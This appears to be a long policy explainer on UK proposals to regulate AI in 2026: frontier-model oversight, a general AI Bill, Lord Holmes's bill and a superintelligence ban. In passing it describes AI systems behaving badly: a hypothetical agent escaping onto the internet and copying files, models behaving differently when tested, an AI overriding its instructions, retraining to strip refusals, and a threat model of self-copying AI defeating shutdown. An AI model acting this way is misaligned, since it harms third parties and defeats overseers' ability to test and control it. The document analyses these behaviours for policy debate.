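But separation might not keep developers as open as they are now. If AISI's findings can lead to a ban, a company will be careful about what it shows AISI, even if another body issues the ban. An Australian parliamentary committee's report on AI addressed a similar problem by recommending limits on how regulators could use certain information that companies have to hand over. According to *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, regulators could not use this information to impose penalties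 but could still investigate independently and penalise a company for what they found. A British bill could treat AISI's test results in the same way, though the regulator would still need to be able to stop a dangerous release based on those results.

Setting up a new body also takes time. *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right*, a Tony Blair Institute paper, accepts that Britain may eventually need a regulator for frontier AI. It describes a debate over whether to create one soon or to wait for a later bill, given that safety standards and scientific understanding are still immature. Ministers could hold interim powers. That would put the power to stop a release into law sooner, although companies might reasonably fear politically motivated decisions.

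### Why should ministers decide how much risk is acceptable?

The committee wants AISI to advise on what a model can do, ministers to decide how much risk the country should accept, and the regulator to enforce the limits. According to SCL, the committee said that companies, the public and Parliament were entitled to know who set the limits and on what evidence, how anyone could challenge them, and who would act if a company broke them.

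This makes sense because scientists can estimate how much a model would help someone attack a hospital, but whether faster medical research is worth that risk is not a scientific question. Company executives currently make that choice, and the people exposed to the danger cannot vote them out, whereas MPs can question a minister and voters can remove a government.

Ministers have interests of their own, though. Successive governments have wanted AI companies to invest in Britain and worried about relations with Washington. Ministers might be blamed if a strict limit led a company to build a data centre elsewhere, but they might have left office before a loose limit caused any harm. Publishing the evidence would make it harder to hide the influence of these interests. Parliament could go further and require ministers to publish AISI's advice and explain any decision to reject it.

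### An imagined model, from training to publication

Suppose a developer whose main laboratory is in London begins training a frontier model called Heron, and ministers have designated models of its kind as high-risk.

**Training.** Halfway through training, the company finds that Heron can carry out long cyber attacks without help. Today, the company must obey data protection and copyright law when it collects training material, but no law limits the abilities it can give the model, and it can choose whether to tell AISI what it has found. Under the proposal, it would need safeguards in place during training, and the regulator could order a pause. The regulator would have to know about the training to do this, so the bill would probably need to require companies to notify it of large projects.

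**Internal use.** The company's engineers then use Heron to write software, including software for training its successor. One weekend a Heron agent gets onto the internet and copies files from a supplier. If the supplier notices and the files contain personal data, it must report the breach. The developer can tell AISI or fix the fault without reporting it. An engineer who thinks managers are ignoring the problem can rely only on the general whistleblowing law.

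Under the proposal, the developer would have to report the agent's break-in, or a failed attempt at one. The regulator could stop further tests until an outside expert had checked the repairs. The engineer could raise the matter through a protected channel.

The company wants to sell Heron as a chatbot. Today it would probably let AISI test the model first. If AISI found a way round the safeguards, the company could release Heron without fixing the problem. Consumer protection, data protection and equality law would apply once the public could use the chatbot.

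The committee's bill would require the company to produce a safety assessment and let independent evaluators examine it. The regulator could delay the launch until the company had repaired the safeguards. If the company decided six months later to let Heron control its customers' computers, that would be a material change of use and would require another assessment.

Finally, the company considers publishing Heron's weights so that anyone can download the model. It can do this today without permission. Thousands of copies might exist within hours, and users could retrain theirs to remove the refusals. The chatbot's assessment would be of little use, because it was based on the safeguards staying in place. A regulator would need to know what Heron could do without them, and could forbid publication while letting the company keep selling the chatbot.

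The regulator could not correct a mistake in this last decision. It could order the company to stop distributing Heron, but it could not order people who already had copies to stop. Only the criminal law and claims for damages would still be of use.

### How would ministers set the thresholds?

Britain has used numerical risk thresholds for industrial hazards. Under the Health and Safety Executive's long-standing guidance, an activity should normally expose a member of the public to no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and a chance of 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Engineers can estimate the risk from a chemical plant because they have records of how often valves and tanks fail.

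No such records exist for frontier AI, and experts' estimates vary enormously. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), describes disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, or about 1% a year, which is a hundred times the limit for industry. Someone who put it at one in a million over the decade would find the risk easily acceptable. These two people could agree on the threshold and still disagree about whether to allow a model.

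Ministers would therefore do better to set limits on what models can do. One limit might be that a model must not enable someone with ordinary scientific training to make a known biological weapon. Evaluators can test this by giving two groups of volunteers a harmless version of the task and letting only one group use the model. Such experiments are slow and expensive, but they measure how much the model helps. Ministers could start from the similar thresholds that the larger developers already use in their safety policies.

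Any threshold would quickly become outdated. At the rate AISI has measured, the length of the cyber tasks that models can reliably complete would grow almost thirtyfold in two years. Ministers could keep up by setting the thresholds in regulations, which are quicker to change than an Act, but MPs can normally only accept or reject regulations, not amend them. The committee wants rules that are both more flexible and accountable to Parliament, but here it would have to trade some of one for the other. Requiring ministers to consult a select committee before changing a threshold would be a reasonable compromise.

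### Who could staff the regulator?

The committee recognised that the government needed the right skills to manage AI safety. AISI has shown that the state can hire good researchers, but it offers them interesting work with the newest models and no enforcement duties. A regulator would also need inspectors, investigators and lawyers. It would be competing with AISI for the same few people who understand frontier models, whom developers pay far more than the civil service does.

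A regulator for a dozen developers could be much smaller than one for thousands of banks. It could also order a company to pay for an independent evaluation instead of doing every test itself. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expects Britain to develop an industry of such evaluators. But evaluators who depend on a few rich clients may hesitate to fail them, as auditors have sometimes done with large companies. It would be safer for the regulator to choose the evaluator and charge the developer.

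The Australian committee proposed putting independent evaluators inside developers, with the same access as employees. For companies that train their models abroad, it suggested working through the international network of AI safety institutes. This would let countries share scarce experts, and Britain could contribute staff from AISI. Evaluators who work closely with a company may come to see things as it does or hope to work there. Clifford's move to Anthropic caused a dispute about this kind of conflict of interest, so the bill should probably include a waiting period before the regulator's senior staff could join a developer.

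### Is evidence of safety before release possible?

The easiest claim for a developer to support is that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If skilled testers have removed the safeguards, given the model good tools and still seen it fail at the simpler steps of an attack, it is unlikely to manage the whole attack. This evidence becomes harder to get as models improve and begin to succeed at those steps.

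The developer must then show that its safeguards work. Testers can try thousands of ways to get round them, and a system that withstands these attempts is safer than an untested one, but testers cannot prove that no other way exists. The results also depend heavily on the test conditions, as OpenAI found with ExploitGym.

Evidence that a model will not misbehave of its own accord is the weakest. A model may act differently when it detects signs that it is being tested, so its behaviour in tests is a poor guide to what it will do elsewhere.

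If "safety-proof evidence" means proof, no frontier developer could provide it, and the bill would amount to a ban. SCL describes the recommendation as an assessment with independent scrutiny, which is more workable. Operators of nuclear plants do something similar when they write a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that a plant is safe enough for a particular use. An AI developer could do the same and state what it did not know.

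The main change would be to move the burden of proof onto companies. A company can now release a model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous, and only the company decides whether they have. Under the committee's plan, a company that could not make a convincing case that its model was safe would have to wait. Waiting can also do harm, especially when a model is useful. Anthropic's Mythos finds software flaws that defenders can repair, and delaying its release would leave those flaws open for longer. The regulator should therefore be able to allow a limited release, for example to security teams, while it considers a wider one.

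### Was the committee united, and has the government replied?

The committee agreed the report on 10 November. Select committees usually agree their reports without a vote, and the formal minutes record any vote that takes place. SCL attributed the recommendations to the committee as a whole and reported no dissent. Members often accept a report when they support most of it, so the two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats might not all vote for every clause of a bill.

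The government's formal reply is due by mid-January 2027. In early December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave a strong indication of what it might say. He told the BBC that no single country could regulate frontier AI by passing a law, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. The day before, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had suggested developers must allow independent testing of their models. When the interviewer asked whether the law could force them to, Reynolds said Britain might then lose access to the models. He said that having rules but "no one to regulate" was just as bad as having the companies and no rules.

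This objection is serious for the parts of the bill that would let a regulator delay or forbid a release, because a foreign developer could respond by not releasing its model in Britain. It is weaker against compulsory incident reporting, which OpenAI told MPs it would accept. Australia may soon provide some evidence of whether developers would withdraw. On 10 November its government announced that frontier developers operating there would have to allow independent evaluation and report incidents promptly, and that a new regulator would enforce this. The plan is not yet law.

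Other ministers have been less definite. In September Narayan wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Burnham's proposed international agreement overlaps with the committee's list. According to 10 Downing Street, it would have developers report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage risks. But for now the Prime Minister is only offering companies AISI's help with evaluation, while the committee would make evaluation compulsory.

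The committee does not object to an international agreement. It asked ministers to publish their objectives for Britain's G20 presidency within three months, by 18 February 2027, with milestones and the names of the ministers responsible. It also opened a call for evidence on a global convention, but insisted that international negotiations must not delay safeguards in the UK.

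## Should there be a general AI law with its own regulator?

The Business Committee's bill would apply to a small number of companies and their most dangerous models. It would do little for someone rejected for a job by an ordinary AI system. Two other proposals in Parliament cover AI throughout society. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a general AI Bill and a new regulator to enforce it. Lord Holmes has proposed an AI Authority that would mainly coordinate Britain's existing regulators. The government has not agreed to either proposal.

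### The harms that the human rights committee found

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026, after an inquiry that began in July 2025, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings. The report concentrates on the rights to equality, to privacy and to an effective remedy. The committee has six members from each House. Six of the twelve are Labour, three are Conservative, two are Liberal Democrat and one is a crossbencher.

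If a company rarely chose women for senior posts, a model trained on its past hiring may mark women down even if no one designed it to. The committee heard about a similar problem in the public sector, where AI profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people. Human managers can be just as biased, but a biased model can affect far more people because hundreds of employers can use it. This is what the committee meant when it warned that AI could cause harm quickly and on a huge scale.

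The threat to privacy begins with training, because developers collect web text that includes personal information. Organisations can also use AI to recognise people's faces in public without their consent. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the committee noted that someone who combines several datasets without names may be able to identify the people in them.

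Remedies also fail because people often do not know that an AI system had a part in a decision about them, and those who do know may be unable to find out how it reached its result. The committee heard about systems that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. Such a worker could not easily show what the system had got wrong.

Witnesses also worried about systems that nobody can fully understand or predict. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* links this part of the committee's findings to the Hugging Face break-in, which showed that AI could override its instructions. Unpredictability is harder to regulate than bias. An auditor can find bias by comparing results for different groups, but that check would not catch a system that behaves well for months and then does something unexpected.

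This evidence is enough to show that the harms occur. But testimony from campaigners, academics and people who have had bad experiences is a weaker guide to how common the harms are, which matters when Parliament decides how much regulation they justify.

### Is the existing law inadequate?

The committee thought so, mainly because the law puts most of the responsibility on whoever uses an AI system, although the companies that design it are usually richer and better placed to prevent harm. No single body coordinates the regulators that each deal with part of the problem.

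One of those regulators, the Information Commissioner's Office, was less worried. It told the committee that the challenges were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq. Its view is credible for data protection law, which applies in every sector, but is weaker evidence about equality law.

A narrow law on frontier models would not have filled these gaps either. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness told the committee in October 2025 that the government had described its promised bill as being about "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected the bill to do little about the effects of recent systems such as ChatGPT.

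### What would the committee's AI Bill do?

The committee made 20 recommendations. Its bill would set duties according to how much harm a system could do, so a system that helped decide who received benefits would face far more requirements than a spam filter.

The top category would cover uses so harmful that the law should ban them. The committee suggested banning subliminal techniques, which influence people without their awareness, and inappropriate profiling or use of biometric data such as face scans. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, it also wanted to ban emotion inference, which means using AI to guess what someone feels from their face, voice or movements. A public consultation would settle the details. Other systems that posed a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could use them.

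The Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted to require companies throughout the supply chain to carry out due diligence, looking for risks to human rights and acting to prevent unacceptable ones. These duties would vary with a company's role and the seriousness of the risk. People would have a right to know when and how an AI system that could significantly affect them was being used.

This resembles the EU's AI Act, which also sorts systems by risk. General-purpose models are hard to sort this way, because the same model can summarise a meeting for one customer and rank job applicants for another. The EU wrote separate rules for these models. The British committee proposed duties at every stage of a system's life, from design to use. A developer would then have to consider how customers might use its model, although it could hardly foresee every use.

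The new regulator would write codes of practice, monitor harms, take complaints and punish companies that broke the rules. It could also test systems before they went on sale and withdraw risky ones, according to *AI & Human Rights*, an analysis from the law firm Brabners (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026).

The committee also wanted to put AISI on a statutory basis. An Act could define the institute's purpose, so that ministers would need Parliament's approval to change it. In 2025 ministers dropped bias from its work simply by announcing the change.

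### What did the government reply?

The government replied on 20 November, six days after the deadline and two days after the Business Committee published its own report. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, its position on the main recommendations was as follows:

- **An AI Bill:** no commitment to introduce one.
- **A statutory oversight body:** no commitment to create one.
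- **AISI:** no commitment to put it on a statutory basis.
- **The existing laws and regulators:** ministers will keep them under review.

Nearly all of the committee's proposed bans, approvals and due diligence duties would need an Act of Parliament, so they cannot go ahead without the bill. The promise of a review repeated much of what Narayan had written to Byrne in September.

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, had argued against this approach when the report came out. According to TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*, he said that if the government waited to see what happened in such a fast-moving industry, it would notice growing risks too late and would not have built the capacity to deal with them. He was right that this capacity takes years to build. Ministers could reasonably answer that they would rather build it in existing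 regulators, but that answer would have been more convincing with a plan for doing so.

Ministers also fear that Britain would lose access to foreign technology if its rules were too strict, as Reynolds told the BBC in early December. There is some precedent. In 2024 Meta held back a new version of its Llama model from the EU, a much larger market than Britain, and blamed the unpredictable regulatory environment. But the objection applies mainly to duties on foreign developers. A rule that a British council must tell people when it uses AI to assess their benefits, for example, would give no American company a reason to leave.

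### Lord Holmes's bill

Lord Holmes introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023, three weeks after the Bletchley Park summit. The Lords passed the bill on 10 May 2024 and sent it to the Commons. Sunak called a general election twelve days later, and the bill lapsed before MPs had dealt with it. Lord Holmes introduced it again in March 2025, under the Labour government.

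Much of the bill would have worked by requiring ministers to make regulations. Its main feature was the AI Authority, which would have:

- checked that existing regulators were taking account of AI and treating it consistently
- looked for gaps between their responsibilities, and reviewed whether laws on product safety, privacy and consumer protection could cope
- monitored risks from AI across the economy
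- accredited independent auditors of AI systems

The bill would also have given the principles of the 2023 white paper a legal basis. Any business that developed, deployed or used AI would have had to appoint an AI officer responsible for its safe and unbiased use. Companies that trained AI would have had to give the Authority a record of the outside data and copyright works they had used. Suppliers would have had to label products and services that involved AI, and businesses would have had to let accredited auditors examine their systems.

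This plan was more modest than the human rights committee's, because existing regulators would have kept most of the enforcement work. But its rule on AI officers was more demanding. Taken literally, the rule would have covered a hairdresser who used a chatbot to answer customers' emails, so ministers would have had to limit it in the regulations. The bill gave the Authority no clear power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

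It made little progress the second time. The bill belonged to the 2024–26 session, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] 2024-26 Alert Sample* shows. It lapsed when that session ended in spring 2026, so a new version would have to start from the beginning. The bill did give campaigners a text to cite, and Human Rights Solidarity referred to it in evidence to the human rights committee. Lord Holmes has since tried to get parts of an AI law into the government's cyber security bill.

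### One AI regulator, or the regulators Britain has?

The Joint Committee on Human Rights invited Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission to answer questions about AI on 4 February 2026 (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). A member of the public with a complaint has to work out whether to approach one of these or another body, such as a financial or medical regulator. The equality commission takes on few individual cases, so many people have to sue. A single regulator could take the complaint and work out which law applied. It would also see when the same model was causing problems in banks, schools and hospitals, which their separate regulators might each treat as minor.

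Another reason to have one body is that Britain could employ one good team of AI testers more easily than a dozen. Testing an AI system takes people with rare and expensive skills, and every regulator now needs some. The equality commission, for example, has to cover all of equality law, and its budget has been about £17 million a year for most of the past decade.

Existing regulators, however, know their own fields, which a new body would take years to learn. The Financial Conduct Authority, for example, has just opened an online observatory of how financial firms use AI. It covers 150 activities and draws on examples from more than 200 organisations, according to the Society for Computers & Law. Ludlam and colleagues warn that a central body might lack this knowledge and apply the same rules to hospitals and law firms.

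Existing regulators can also act now. When Meta launched its personal AI agent, Muse, in Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority used current consumer law, and Meta made its terms fairer for British customers. The authority worked with Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Financial Conduct Authority through their joint Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. That is a good answer to the complaint that regulators do not coordinate, although the equality commission is not a member of the forum. Existing law plainly applied to Muse, so the case does not show how regulators would handle a harm that no law covers.

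A single regulator could also add to the work it was supposed to simplify. A bank that uses AI to assess loans would still answer to the financial regulator and the Information Commissioner, and would now answer to the AI regulator too. Since nearly every organisation may soon use AI for something, a body in charge of all AI would overlap with almost every other regulator in the country. (Cyber security has its own version of this argument, where Lord Birt, a crossbench peer, has proposed a single regulator.)

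Sophie Sheldon of the law firm Simmons & Simmons thought the government could either move towards a single body or keep refining its present approach, but that pressure for a single legislative solution was growing, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The EU combines the two approaches. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities, including financial regulators, handle particular uses. This division makes sense for Britain too. A hospital regulator can judge how a hospital uses an AI system, but no existing British regulator is responsible for examining the underlying model, so a new body would add most there.

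### Who would be responsible for a biased hiring tool?

Suppose an American developer offers a frontier model to other businesses. A software company in Leeds uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain uses the tool to choose whom to interview. The model gives lower scores to people with career gaps, many of whom are women who have looked after children. One of these women applies and is rejected.

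She can take the supermarket to an employment tribunal for indirect discrimination, which means using a rule or practice that puts a group such as women at a disadvantage without a good enough reason. The supermarket is responsible even though it did not know what the model was doing. But she first has to produce facts that suggest discrimination, even though she cannot see other applicants' scores and may not know that the supermarket used AI.

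Data protection law gives a job applicant more rights if a supermarket's decision to reject her was entirely automated. The supermarket must then tell her about the decision, let her challenge it and offer human intervention. If a recruiter looked at each rejection for a few seconds and clicked to approve it, the supermarket might argue that these safeguards did not apply. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted to prevent this, and said that a person's mere presence in the process did not count as meaningful involvement.

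Under existing law, the Information Commissioner's Office can examine the companies that make hiring software as well as the employers that use it. In 2024 it examined several providers of AI recruitment tools and made almost 300 recommendations. But it can act on unfair hiring only through data protection law.

| | Law today | The human rights committee's AI Bill | Lord Holmes's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
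| American developer | Data protection law where it applies; probably no duty to the applicant under equality law | Due diligence on risks to human rights, in proportion to its role | Records of training data; independent audits |
| Software company | Data protection law; liability for discrimination only in limited circumstances | Due diligence; perhaps approval before the tool goes on sale | An AI officer, labelling and independent audits |
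| Supermarket | Liability for discrimination; safeguards for entirely automated decisions | The same, with a duty to tell applicants when and how it uses AI | The same, with an AI officer |
| Where the applicant can complain | Employment tribunal; Information Commissioner | The new regulator as well | The same as today, with the Authority looking for gaps |

The human rights committee's bill would help her most, because she would learn about the AI and could ask one regulator to look at all three companies. The bill's duty on the developer would be hard to apply, because the developer might never have heard of the supermarket, and its model might score applicants fairly with different instructions. A sensible regulator would probably expect the developer to test for common kinds of bias and give its customers the results, and the software company to test the finished tool.

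If the tool also scored applicants on how confident or honest they seemed in video interviews, the proposed ban on emotion inference would probably make that part illegal. The Business Committee's regulator would be unlikely to deal with any of this, since it would check the underlying model for dangers such as cyber attacks.

### What would a general law leave undone about loss of control?

A general law could affect the risk of losing control of AI in two ways. The human rights committee wanted the law's duties to begin when a company designs a system, before anyone uses it. According to Mondaq, it also wanted to prohibit the development of very powerful AI, such as artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most mental work) and artificial superintelligence. But it left the details of its prohibitions to a consultation, and those details would be far harder to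 settle for general intelligence than for AI that infers emotions. Sobel put a separate bill on superintelligence before the Commons in the same month.

The committee's more developed proposals concern harm to people affected by AI systems. In its summary of the new regulator's role, it lists codes of practice, transparency requirements and sanctions, but no power to pause training. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, by contrast, separately considered how to contain and control models still inside the laboratory. Such controls would have applied to tests like those that went wrong in the summer, at least if they took place in Britain.

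A general regulator would also struggle to give rare dangers enough attention. Its work would come largely from complaints, and people complain about harm that has already happened to them. It might receive thousands of complaints about loans, jobs and benefits, and none about a model that was about to escape from a test. An Act could deal with this by giving frontier models a separate team and budget, but the result would be much like putting the Business Committee's regulator inside the general one.

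Jurisdiction would also be a problem. A British law can apply to a foreign company through the products it sells in Britain, which is enough to regulate a hiring tool but gives much less control over a model that a company is still training in California.

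## What would the bill to ban superintelligence do, and who supports it?

Alex Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate artificial superintelligence in the UK, with sentences of up to life in prison. It would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, introduced the bill as a backbencher on 8 September 2026, six days before the committee called for a much broader law.

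Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in the main chamber in favour of a new law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes his warning that a superintelligence would amount to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

ControlAI, a non-profit group that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote the bill with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Backbenchers often introduce a bill with only a title and a summary, but ControlAI had already published a full draft. Pinsent Masons quotes a definition of superintelligence from the bill that matches the draft's almost word for word.

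### What counts as superintelligence?

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage British security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities in their work: the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition does not mention intelligence, although people usually use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds human ability.

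This avoids having to judge how clever a machine is compared with a person. A similar American bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would sometimes require that judgment, which is much easier in some cases than others.

The definition would clearly cover an AI agent that copied itself to data centres in several countries, made money to pay for more computing power, defeated every attempt by GCHQ and the police to shut it down, and could do serious damage. Sobel described this kind of system to MPs.

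The bill would allow a system that designs drugs far better than any human chemist but only answers scientists' questions, because it could not stop the police or the army from doing their jobs. ControlAI wants to keep this kind of AI.

The bill's definition of superintelligence is hardest to apply to powerful tools that people control. It does not require a system to act on its own, so it could cover a hacking model that a hostile state might use to disable police and military networks across Britain, although most people would call that model a weapon. It could also cover software that directs a swarm of drones capable of defeating the British army. The ban binds the Crown, so the Ministry of Defence could not build such a system either.

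The bill's definition of superintelligence doesn't include the word "autonomously", which may be an oversight. An earlier amendment that Sobel championed, on shutting down AI in an emergency, defined superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security", according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Adding a similar word to the bill would exclude most tools under human control.

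### Restricting the steps towards it

A developer may not know that a system meets the definition of superintelligence until the system exists, and by then a ban would be too late. The bill therefore also covers three kinds of "precursor", which the Home Secretary would have to specify in regulations.

| Precursor | What the draft includes | What the bill would do |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Specialised computing power for AI | Make the main suppliers record who uses it, how much and for what, and make all suppliers report suspected offences |
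| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons, all without meaningful human direction | Make developers take precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering training data |
| Accelerants | AI that does a large part of AI research on its own | Ban it |

The ban on accelerants is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement. It would require a person to approve the aims and methods before each important stage of the research. A developer could let AI write the code for an experiment that a researcher had designed, but it would be illegal to let the AI choose its own experiments and move from one to the next without approval. The maximum sentence would be the same as for building a superintelligence.

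Under the rules on skills, an improvement would count if an expert in testing AI would see it as a meaningful increase in what the system could do. Before making rules on precautions, the Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament what threats they addressed and why they went no further than necessary, then review that explanation at least every six months. But these rules would take effect unless either House voted to reject them, so MPs might never debate them.

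Clause 7 goes further by treating work designed to improve one of the four skills as helping to develop superintelligence, an offence that also carries a possible life sentence. Some security companies break into their clients' networks, with permission, to find weaknesses. If one trained an AI agent to do this better, its staff might commit the same crime as someone who set out to build a superintelligence. Under the draft, showing that the work was meant to do good would not be a defence.

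### Penalties and powers

A company that broke the main ban would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, with further daily fines if it continued. The court would have to confiscate the models, data and specialised equipment involved and normally order their destruction. Employees who took part would be guilty too, unless they could show that they had not meant to, could not reasonably have known, and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it.

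Rules this harsh could lead people to hide accidents. The bill would therefore require ministers to set up a scheme for companies to report their own mistakes, and to give immunity to whistleblowers who acted in good faith and had tried to prevent breaches.

The Home Secretary would have four main powers:

- to send inspectors to business premises, where they could test any AI system
- to order a company to suspend an activity
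- to order a company to preserve evidence
- to give an emergency direction, for up to six months at a time, if one of the four skills in a company's AI system was approaching a level that put national security at risk

Inspectors could stop the company from watching their tests or keeping the results. This is sensible because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. The emergency power is the most far-reaching because the Home Secretary could use it against a company that had broken no law. The draft does not give companies a right of appeal, so they would have to rely on judicial review, in which a court considers whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one.

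The Business Committee would leave these decisions to a separate regulator, with AISI as its adviser. The bill would let ministers delegate enforcement to a public body but does not name one. Sobel had suggested AISI for this role in the LabourList article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (December 2025).

The offences would apply only where a substantial part of the work took place in the UK. That could include organisational work, so Google DeepMind, which is based in London, might break the law by planning a model there and training it in the United States. The bill would not stop a team working entirely in California from building superintelligence, but it would ban anyone from running it in the UK.

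### The duty to seek a worldwide ban

The Home Secretary would also have to seek a treaty banning superintelligence everywhere, with inspections and measures to persuade other countries to join. This would be an unusual task for the minister responsible for the police and borders, and the Foreign Secretary would presumably have to help. The bill would require a ministerial meeting with other countries in each half of the year and an annual progress report to Parliament.

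No law can make other governments agree to a treaty. But the annual reports would give MPs something specific to question ministers about.

The government would also have to plan for what to do if someone, in Britain or abroad, built a superintelligence anyway. The plans would cover the armed forces, essential services and how the government would keep working. Officials would have to rehearse them every six months.

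### How ControlAI won over parliamentarians

ControlAI began briefing members of Parliament in September 2024. In *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, a staff member wrote that MPs and their assistants had said nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". The group kept the word, and by December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. By July 2026 more than 125 had signed, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* ControlAI's funders include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

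Most of this support seems to have come from meetings. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers directly produced only about five to ten supporters.

Some signatories then began campaigning themselves. On 29 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer and former minister, opened a Lords debate on an international moratorium on superintelligence and thanked ControlAI for its support, as Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026) records. Baroness Berger, a former Labour MP, has also led the campaign.

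However, the number of signatures overstates support for Sobel's bill. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, but not a ban. ControlAI staff started with this broader message and began to argue for a ban as parliamentarians learned more about the issue.

A version of the list from spring 2026 names 120 supporters: 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The table groups the MPs by the party for which they won their seats in 2024.

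| Party | MPs who had signed by spring 2026 | MPs elected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25 | 411 |
| Scottish National Party (SNP) | 5 | 9 |
| Green | 4 | 4 |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 |
| Conservative | 3 | 121 |
| Liberal Democrat | 1 | 72 |
| Social Democratic and Labour Party | 1 | 2 |
| Alliance | 1 | 1 |

The campaign had done best among the smaller parties, which cannot pass a law by themselves, though none of Reform UK's five MPs elected in 2024 had signed. The list predates the summer's incidents. It also predates Sir Ed Davey's call in September for a global treaty to pause superintelligent AI, so the Liberal Democrat figure is a poor guide to that party's current view.

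Conservative support was stronger in the Lords. The peers on the list include Viscount Camrose, who was minister for AI under Sunak. City AM reported that Camrose wanted binding global rules with "tripwires" for highly powerful models, requiring developers to test them and fit them with off switches. Such rules would be stricter than anything the Sunak government proposed, but they would not be a ban.

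### The letter to Burnham

A letter sent on 11 September is better evidence of support, because it asked Prime Minister Burnham to back the bill. More than 70 parliamentarians signed it (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). They also wanted him to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement.

The signatories included 15 former ministers. Among those who signed were Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service; John McDonnell, Labour's shadow chancellor under Jeremy Corbyn; Lord Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister; and Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland. Stan mentions Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and SNP signatories but does not give a total for each party.

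All four politicians named here had already signed ControlAI's statement, so the letter at least partly reflected existing support. Even if every signatory had been an MP, they would have made up little more than a tenth of the Commons.

Some politicians who worry about superintelligence want something other than a ban. Two days before the letter, Darren Jones, the former Labour minister, called for a treaty on its "regulated and safe development", which implies that someone will eventually build it. Jones said this was not "a ban on innovation or scientific endeavour", according to LBC.

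### What do the polls show?

Polls suggest that a ban would be popular, but campaigners commissioned them. In a YouGov poll of about 2,300 British adults for ControlAI in January 2025, 60% favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI. This ban was broader than Sobel's, because a system can be smarter than people without threatening national security.

The Future of Life Institute surveyed about 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025. About 64% felt that developers should not build superintelligence until it was shown to be safe or controllable, according to Futurism's *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon*. Another 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute published the results alongside an open letter, signed by Sobel, calling for a prohibition.

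The American question was about a conditional ban, which is easier to support than a permanent one. Neither question asked people to weigh a ban against slower medical research or the chance that another country would build superintelligence first. The polls show many people are uneasy about superintelligence, but they are weak evidence of what voters would think of the bill after hearing both sides.

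### Why did the government refuse?

On the day Sobel introduced the bill, the government made clear that it would not support it. Stan reported that the government did not think the bill was the right approach. But ministers were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

Ministers had already explained their caution. In a written answer on 3 December 2025, Narayan told MPs that superintelligence was the subject of considerable debate and uncertainty, but the possibility had to be taken seriously. AISI's job was to gather evidence about the risks. On 9 September 2026, the Cabinet Office answered questions about AI risks more generally and said that no country could tackle them alone.

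Supporters think the uncertainty is a reason to act. In a guest commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, a writer with long experience of nuclear policy recalled that scientists feared the first atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extremely unlikely and went ahead. Nobody can do a similar calculation for superintelligence. The comparison is a good argument for not building it yet, but whether Parliament must pass a ban now depends on how close developers are to building it and whether ministers would have time to act later.

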